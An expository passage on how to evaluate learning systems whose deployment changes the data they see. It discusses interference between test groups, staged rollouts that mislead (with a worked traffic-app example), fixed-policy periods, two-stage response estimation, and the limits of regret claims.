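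This calculation assumes that the groups don't affect each other. If one recommender learns from all users, what it learns from one group can change what the others see. Luo and colleagues examine this risk in their experiment. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the recommender, trained only on that group's data. If users influence each other directly, the company may have to randomise whole cities, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

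A staged rollout gives a new policy to a small share of users before expanding to more. This limits the damage from a bad update if the company measures the right outcome, but a small trial can mislead when the response depends on the number of users. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the strength of the response to a traffic app is roughly proportional to its user base. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes, while a side road takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses it, with the time rising in proportion to its share of drivers. If the app sends 1% of drivers down the side road, their trip takes 10.2 minutes and the new route looks excellent, but the trip would take 30 minutes if the app sent everyone that way.

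Holding a policy fixed for everyone avoids this problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the trade-off. Each new deployment shifts the data, while waiting brings more data from the same distribution but postpones improvement. As in mini-batching, each period has to outlast the effects of the previous policy, which can be slow to fade. A platform where effects last about four weeks might discard four weeks of data and measure for another four, so it could test only six policies a year. It would also have to separate the policies' effects from seasonal effects.

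Operators can also estimate how people respond and use the estimate to predict the results of policies they haven't tried. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first learns how the data depend on the model and then optimises the model against that estimate. Its predictions for untried policies are only as good as the assumed form of the response, such as a linear shift.

All of these methods measure regret over a limited time. A claim of linear regret would need evidence that the daily gap between the learner and a fixed policy stays roughly constant while the learner keeps learning. Even then, the gap might close later. None of the field studies above ran a learner and a fixed policy side by side for long enough to test this.
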